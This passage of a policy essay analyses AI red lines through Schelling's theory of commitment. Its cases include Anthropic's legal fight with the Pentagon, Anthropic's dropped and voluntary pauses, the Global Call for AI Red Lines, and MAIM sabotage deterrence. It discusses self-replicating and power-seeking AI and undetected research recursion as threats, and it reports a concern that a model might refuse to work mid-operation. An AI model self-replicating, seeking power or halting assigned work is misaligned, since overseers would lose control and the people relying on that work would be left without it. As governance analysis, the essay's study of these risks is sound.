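Hegseth had used two different laws, so the dispute went to two courts. Anthropic (2026) notes in its brief to the federal appeals court in Washington that a California court had temporarily blocked one designation on 26 March. On 8 April, the appeals court declined to suspend the other. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges did so even though they thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm while it waited.

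In August the California judge, Rita Lin, struck down the designation before her as "unlawful retaliation" (quoted in Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with Anthropic. On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters reports in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down during an important military operation.

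Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the dissenting judge thought Congress had written the law for hostile states and saboteurs, not for a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to do so, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

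Anthropic says the designation it received after standing firm has cost it billions of dollars in business. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said that about 90% of the department's classified AI work had moved to other suppliers by September. Anthropic still raised $81 billion on 19 November in the largest stock market flotation on record, although Ball had warned in February that the label could threaten the company's existence by scaring off investors.

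### One reputation or two

Most of the evidence suggests that observers judged the two limits separately. Mowshowitz quoted the 14% figure after the meeting of 24 February, when version 3.0 was already out or about to appear, so the revision had not persuaded traders that Anthropic would yield to the Pentagon. But there is no earlier price to compare it with, and the figure might have been even lower without the revision. In an April post, Mowshowitz credited the company with standing up to the Pentagon but also said it had broken its word. The journalist Garrison Lovely praised the stand too, while calling self-regulation a farce. One reader of Mowshowitz's post did connect the two limits. He had lost faith in Anthropic over the promise to pause, and would now rather assume that it would give in to Hegseth and be pleasantly surprised if it didn't.

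Downs and Jones's condition about similar pressures explains why most people might separate Anthropic's promise to pause from its limits on military use. Keeping the promise could have left Anthropic behind its rivals, while keeping the limits put it in conflict with a customer and the government.

The two limits also differed in when keeping them would hurt the company. Mowshowitz says he has much more hope for a company taking a stand "right now" than for one that says it will take the same stand later. A company that promises to pause in three years gives up nothing yet, and neither its leaders nor observers know how close its competitors will be or what its investors will demand. When Anthropic refused Hegseth, it knew the threat and accepted the consequences, so observers didn't have to predict what it would do. Yudkowsky says that, as far as he can recall, AI companies have almost always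 abandoned expensive safety promises when the time came to keep them. If that is right, a new promise of this kind should persuade few people, even if it is sincere.

A deadline also makes it obvious when a company has given way, and Hegseth's ultimatum left no room to do so gradually. By contrast, Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worries that without fixed thresholds danger could build up gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. This would resemble salami tactics, in which someone crosses a limit in steps too small for any one to provoke a response, except that the company would be crossing its own limit.

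But keeping a limit now is weak evidence that a company will keep one later under different pressures. Anthropic's refusal is good evidence that it would refuse a similar demand from the same government next year, but not that it would stop training a model while a rival was overtaking it.

### What other companies did

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the night the deadline expired. It agreed to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, but said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. It would provide the models only through the cloud, keep its own safeguards running and involve security-cleared employees. After criticism, it amended the contract a few days later to state that the military would not intentionally use its models for domestic surveillance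 of Americans.

On paper, OpenAI kept limits close to those Anthropic was defending. The main difference is that OpenAI's terms rely on existing law and policy, so the Pentagon could accept them without conceding that a supplier may impose its own restrictions. The dispute was over that principle, and OpenAI yielded on it after Anthropic had refused.

Employees of Google and OpenAI had warned of this in an open letter before the deadline. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each afraid that the other would give in, and that the strategy could work only if neither knew where the other stood. Anthropic's refusal set a weak precedent. A company considering the same stand now knows that the Pentagon may blacklist it and move its work to competitors within months, although it also knows that Anthropic survived.

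The Responsible Scaling Policy had set a stronger precedent in the other direction. Within months of its first publication, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and Anthropic credits these policies with helping to shape later laws in California and New York. Mowshowitz expects that withdrawing the promise will make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety. That may happen, but companies had begun loosening their commitments earlier. In April 2025, ten months before version 3.0, OpenAI announced that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may have been following Anthropic, which had published its escape clause six months before, though Karnofsky had also publicly recommended such clauses.

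An escape clause works like the flexible wording that Reiter found in alliance treaties. It lets a company retreat without breaking its word, but makes the promise less reliable. The exception here applies when a careless rival is moving ahead, which is when people need the promise most. If several companies have such clauses, each one's restraint depends on all the others, and a single reckless release could free them all from their limits at once.

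How much the clause reduces credibility depends partly on whether outsiders can check that its condition has been met. OpenAI's condition is that a rival releases a system, which everyone can see. OpenAI also said it would confirm that the risks had changed before making any adjustment, and would acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Anthropic's clause in version 2 covered a rival that was "about to pass" a threshold, and outsiders would usually have had to take Anthropic's word for that.

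Anthropic never used its clause to justify dropping the promise. The clause applied if a company's rivals had passed a dangerous threshold first, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was arguably in the lead by early 2026. He reads version 3.0 as allowing Anthropic to cross such thresholds before anyone else. Critics could more easily see that this retreat was different from the one the clause excused, because Anthropic had stated the excuse in advance.

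### A pause that nobody had promised

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches human values and intentions). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He says no incident prompted the delay. A commenter on the post says Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to safety work.

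The delay counts against the view that Anthropic would never slow down while its rivals kept going. It also fits Karnofsky's argument that a company can drop the promise to pause and still pause when it sees good reason to. Mowshowitz had said in April that he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and gave up something important by doing so. He didn't say how long the pause would have to be, and six weeks is short compared with the multi-year pauses that Karnofsky thought the old policy might have required.

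But Anthropic had not promised the delay, so the delay was not evidence that it keeps its promises. Observers should treat a voluntary pause as evidence of a company's current priorities and its willingness to make sacrifices. They still can't tell whether the company would pause when it would rather not, which the 2023 promise was meant to assure them of. Rivals couldn't plan around the delay either, because they had no reason to expect it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made this complaint about an earlier slowdown when he told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions.

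Anthropic could make the next delay more informative by announcing its conditions beforehand and letting outsiders check whether it had met them. Amodei's essay makes a much vaguer promise. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes him as saying that a general halt to AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", but he gives no threshold for that change of mind, and Anthropic alone would decide whether it had happened.

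## Red lines set by governments and international campaigns

Governments that define a red line loosely keep the same freedom as Amodei to decide when it applies. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling warns that if a country leaves itself loopholes, its opponent will expect it to use them. The West had clearly promised to hold West Berlin, but its commitment to the city as a whole was vaguer. When the Wall went up, Western governments could decide that their commitment didn't require them to knock it down, and Schelling thinks the Soviets had probably expected that.

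### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

On 22 September 2025, more than 50 organisations and 200 prominent people, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They urged governments to reach an international political agreement by the end of 2026, according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's website. With less than four weeks left, there is no sign that governments will meet the deadline. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that in September President Trump still opposed even a federal law. But no government had promised to meet the deadline, so missing it would not break a commitment or give anyone a new reason to doubt existing ones.

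The call describes the dangers in general terms and lists its example red lines on a separate Q&A page. These examples would prohibit, among other things, letting AI systems launch nuclear weapons, using AI for mass surveillance, and deploying systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction or that copy themselves without permission. Habryka objected that almost none of these is a red line, because a red line needs an identifiable threshold that sets off a drastic response. He thought AI systems had arguably already crossed the line on helping people build weapons of mass destruction, and that people were plainly using AI for mass surveillance. He also worried that the signatories had agreed to very different things without realising it.

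Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the campaign's organisers, replied that the call was a first step and that a technical body could work out the thresholds later. He conceded that limits on AI behaviour have a grey area, but said an arbitrary threshold can still work. Safety rules for aircraft and nuclear plants might allow a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year, and it would matter little if the number had one more zero or one fewer.

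Segerie is right that a line does not have to be natural, but somebody has to fix it before a case comes up. Suppose governments agree to ban systems that help people build biological weapons, and then one of the most valuable companies in one of those countries releases a model that gives partial help. To enforce the ban, the government would have to stop that company. If the agreement lets the government decide whether partial help counts, it will be tempted to decide that it doesn't, and the company can plan on that. The essay on the OECD's website proposes defining what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly unacceptable, then using test cases to narrow the space between them. This is easier for self-replication, which involves identifiable actions, than for "power-seeking", which might include asking for more computing power to finish a harmless task.

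Setting too many red lines can also weaken them because, as Schelling argued, a country can get exceptionally concerned about only so many things. The campaign's examples run from nuclear launch decisions to chatbots that don't disclose that they are AI. Nobody would believe a threat of drastic action over an undisclosed chatbot, but calling both limits "red lines" encourages people to put them in the same class. If governments then ignored a breach of the chatbot limit, they could weaken the nuclear one. UNESCO's 193 member states have already adopted a recommendation against using AI for mass surveillance, and breaching it has had few visible consequences.

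However, Schelling's point is about exceptional responses. A criminal code can contain thousands of prohibitions because courts enforce them routinely, with penalties that suit the offence. Governments could therefore have many AI rules, provided they promise a drastic response to violations of only a few.

A list of red lines may also suggest that anything missing from it is allowed. In a speech before the Korean War, Secretary of State Dean Acheson described an American defence perimeter that left out South Korea. Schelling thought the communist side may have concluded that the United States would not fight there, though he knew of no decisive evidence that the speech influenced the attack.

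### What AI researchers think of red lines

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked 25 researchers about a red line on AI systems that do AI research on their own. They invited 182 people and held the interviews in August and September 2025. Seven participants worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were split on whether a red line was a good response.

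Even supporters saw a problem with a precise line. One forecaster said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. For example, a limit on coding test scores is easy to check, but a model could exceed it without being able to run a research programme, or could run one without exceeding it. A limit on "autonomous self-improvement" is tied directly to the danger but is hard to measure. Schelling's advice to define commitments tightly therefore works less well for AI than it did for West Berlin, where the line enclosed the territory the West wanted to protect.

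Enforcing a red line also looks foolish if crossing it turns out to be harmless. One researcher at a leading company expected any threshold chosen now to look "pretty silly" later, because AI systems might pass it without much happening. A government that had promised a drastic response would then have to stop a harmless project or ignore the crossing, and either choice would make its next red line harder to defend.

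Almost all the participants favoured transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its research. Reports commit nobody to a response, so a government can't lose credibility by not responding. They could still make a later red line easier to enforce, since 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable systems for internal use, where outsiders would not see a red line being crossed. The sample was small and not random, and participants' views may have changed since 2025. Field and colleagues also used an AI model to sort the interviews into positions, so the participants' reasons are more useful than the exact balance of opinion.

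### Crossing a threshold by degrees

Schelling illustrates salami tactics with a child who is told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, then stands up, then wades, and soon the parents are calling out not to swim out of sight. A state can do the same at a border by sending a patrol across and calling it an accident if anyone objects. If nobody does, it sends a larger one, and each tolerated crossing becomes a precedent for the next.

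AI capabilities can cross a threshold this way without anyone intending it. Segerie cited a fairly exact line from OpenAI's safety framework. If OpenAI's AI made a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and kept up that pace for several months, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified strong enough safeguards. In OpenAI's example, a generation would then take four weeks, which implies that it took about 20 weeks in 2024.

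Suppose that each new model makes research 20% faster than the last one did, starting from the 2024 pace, and that measurements can be 15% too high or too low. These numbers are illustrative.

| New model | True speed-up | Range of measurements | Has it crossed the fivefold line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7th | 3.6 | 3.0–4.1 | No |
| 8th | 4.3 | 3.7–4.9 | No |
| 9th | 5.2 | 4.4–5.9 | Yes, but the company can dispute it |
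| 10th | 6.2 | 5.3–7.1 | Yes, on any measurement |

The ninth model crosses the line, but a company that would rather not stop can point to a measurement of 4.4. When the tenth clearly crosses it, the company can say that this model is only 20% faster than one nobody objected to. Requiring the speed-up to last for several months makes this worse. If a generation takes four weeks, the company will complete three more in the 12 weeks needed to confirm the first crossing.

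One remedy is to act earlier. A trigger set at a measured speed-up of three would go off by the seventh model, at least two models before the real line, even if the measurement was 15% too low. But the company might then stop sooner than it needed to, which some of the researchers feared.

Another remedy is to have a response small enough to use against a small breach. In 1945 French troops occupied part of northern Italy against Allied policy and said they would treat any attempt to remove them as hostile. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until the troops left, and Schelling says this worked. A regulator that can delay one model can respond credibly to the ninth model in the table, while a government that can only threaten to close the company will probably do nothing.

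### Deterring AI projects by threatening sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that states should deter one another's most dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Of all the proposed AI red lines, this one most resembles the commitment to defend Berlin that Schelling wrote about.

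Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, might be able to disarm or dominate its rivals. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Rivals therefore have a strong motive to stop such a project before it succeeds, and they have the means, because the data centres are too large to hide and security at most AI companies is lax. A state that expects rivals to intervene has less reason to start. The proposed responses escalate from covert interference with training to cyberattacks and physical strikes.

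IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* treats the proposal largely as a forecast that countries will attack such projects. This fits Schelling's view that a commitment was "not so much a policy as a prediction".

The main example of a line is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems does AI research without human help. MIRI, a research institute that favours preventing advanced AI development altogether, objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this line comes too late. Once such a fleet is running, a rival might have very little time to notice and respond. Progress towards the line is also gradual, since each new model speeds up researchers a little more, and this invites salami tactics. MIRI also finds the proposal circular, because it relies on the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but without inspections a state may not know when to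 carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals have never said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid.

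Schelling agrees that ambiguity can help a threat, but only if the country making it has a reputation for "sometimes, unpredictably, reacting where it need not", which makes loopholes less inviting. The United States built its reputation for using force over many decades, but no state is known for attacking AI projects. The power grid also differs from an AI project because everyone would notice a blackout at once, whereas a recursion might do no visible harm until it was too late.

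The threat of sabotage may be weak. MIRI notes that developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In the essay's war games, the American and Chinese sides sabotaged each other, and both continued more slowly. A delay may not deter a government that thinks its survival depends on winning. The other side would then have to threaten wider attacks, which are harder to believe and more dangerous to carry out. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage is useful even then, because it forces the rival to spend money on protecting its project and shows how far others will go.

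### After an unanswered crossing

Suppose the United States warns China against starting a recursion, China starts one, and the United States does not respond. Like the Soviets in Schelling's California example, Beijing could conclude that Washington had accepted automated research and would accept whatever it produced. If Washington then attacked over a later step, Beijing would see the attack as unprovoked rather than as the consequence of ignoring a warning.

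How much credibility American inaction would cost depends on whether China thinks the United States detected the project. In the earlier numerical model, a breach lowered the chance that an actor would keep its next commitment from 66% to 41%. If China thinks there was only an even chance that American intelligence detected the project, inaction is weaker evidence of a lack of resolve, and China would still expect a response to 60% of the crossings that the United States detected. Poor monitoring therefore protects a state's reputation, but it also weakens the state's threat. If the United States detects only half of all crossings, China would expect a response to only 30% of them, and even before the first crossing it would have expected a response to only 33%.

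Secret sabotage creates a similar problem. Hendrycks and Khoja say the risk of sabotage can deter even when nobody can tell who was responsible. That may be true of the next training run, but a reputation for enforcing red lines depends on others seeing what happened. If Washington sabotages a Chinese training run and the engineers blame faulty chips, Washington has delayed the project without persuading anyone that it enforces its red lines.

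### Why a threat needs an assurance

A threat gives someone a choice only if complying keeps them safe. Schelling writes that "One more step and I shoot" works only with the implied promise not to shoot if the other person stops. He once used a vague threat of anger to make one of his children behave, which worked until another child pointed out that "Daddy's mad already." Similarly, a state that expects its enemy to attack whatever it does has more reason to strike first.

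These assurances are easiest to believe when both sides are maintaining the status quo, because each day without an attack confirms them. They are harder to believe when a threat is meant to make the target stop or undo something it is already doing, which Schelling calls "compellence". The target then has to know how far to retreat, by when, and whether a second demand will follow. Since the United States and China are already building advanced AI, a threat of sabotage would often be compellence. If China paused one project, it would want to know that the United States would not next demand that it close the data centre.

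China would also have to believe that the United States would not use its own AI against it in the meantime. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could make that promise credible, to reduce the risk that a frightened rival starts a war. In the hardest case, everyone knows that the United States is about to gain a decisive advantage, one that would let it get its way indefinitely whatever others did. Making a sacrifice now to show good intentions would not help, because an aggressive government would make the same sacrifice. It has even more to gain than a peaceful one from keeping its rivals calm until it is ready.

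Reputation doesn't solve the problem either. A country normally keeps its word because others can punish it later, but a state with a decisive advantage might no longer care what they do. The interdependence of commitments would then stop working when people most needed it, because the United States would have few other commitments that it still needed others to believe. Its intentions could also change after an election or because power had changed its leaders' aims.

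Patell and Guest consider stronger measures. The United States could put assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its promise, though the assets might be worth little compared with world dominance. It could also build AI systems that refuse to help attack another country's sovereignty. But developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and a rival would need to know that no secret system lacked the restriction. Even a system that refused reliably might invent something that people could later turn into a weapon.

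Reassurance has better prospects in a more realistic case, where rivals doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use that advantage to destroy them. The United States then has to make them only somewhat more confident of their safety, and a combination of diplomacy, legal limits and restrictions on AI systems might be enough. Hendrycks and Khoja say that states cannot trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them. If they are right, a threat of sabotage is also less likely to work, because a state that stopped development would still fear the rival that had threatened it.

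### Pledges that companies make to governments

Governments have also asked companies to set limits for themselves. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to identify levels of risk that advanced AI must not exceed without effective safeguards. Twenty technology organisations have signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the same summit. They promised to publish thresholds for intolerable risk before the next summit, in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds.

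Several companies missed that date and faced no penalty. The larger weakness is that each company chooses its own thresholds and can revise them. Anthropic, which signed at Seoul, later dropped its promise to pause, and whether this also broke the Seoul commitment depends on how one reads the commitment. Schelling's problem of the lenient reading applies here too, and in this case the company is interpreting a line it set itself.

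The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities is even further from setting a red line. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, to give the responsible staff enough authority, and to submit to outside evaluation. A board committee at each company would review its progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

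The agreement had no dates at first, but on 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force set deadlines for four of its goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies must form internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also set January dates for board reviews. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is no penalty for missing a deadline.

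The dates are an improvement, because anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor. But meeting them will be only weak evidence that a company is serious about safety. Suppose observers think there is a 60% chance that a company is serious, and that serious companies would hire an auditor on time in 99% of cases and others in 90%. Meeting the deadline would raise their estimate only to 62%, while missing it would lower it to 13%. The reported terms also do not specify what a company must do if the auditor finds a model unsafe, which is when keeping the commitment would become expensive.

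### What a binding rule would change

In the third chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling observes that laws and conventions offer a graceful way out of a contest of nerve. A country that declines to compete because a rule forbids it does not appear to have lost its nerve, so its reputation suffers no lasting harm. AI companies are in a similar contest, since one that pauses alone may look as if it has fallen behind. If the law makes every company pause under the same conditions, nobody can infer anything about a company's ambition from its pause.

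A binding rule also makes a limit independent of the company's resolve. A regulator or court decides whether a model has crossed the line, and the company cannot release itself by revising its policy. Schelling says that even carefully drafted statutes leave areas of doubt, but a court can settle a doubtful case without either side having to prove how much it is willing to lose. The European Union's AI Act already bans certain uses of AI, such as public social scoring. A threshold for what a model can do would be harder to write, for the reasons the researchers gave, though a regulator could adjust it in public as the evidence changed.

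The government would still have to enforce the rule. If it excused its most important AI company, other companies would expect the same treatment, and its remaining AI rules would lose credibility. The law would shift the commitment problem from the company to the state. This helps only if the state would lose less by enforcing the limit than the company would by keeping it, and a government that believes it is racing China might lose at least as much.

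Usually no court can compel states to obey. A treaty could still let American and Chinese leaders hold back without appearing weak at home, if each could check that the other was doing the same. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without a way to detect and stop violations, and they think the threat of sabotage could lead states to build a system for doing so. MIRI would start with things that are easier to monitor, such as the manufacture of advanced chips and their concentration in data centres. A red line there would be further from the danger and would block some useful AI, but a government could detect a violation while it still had time to respond.
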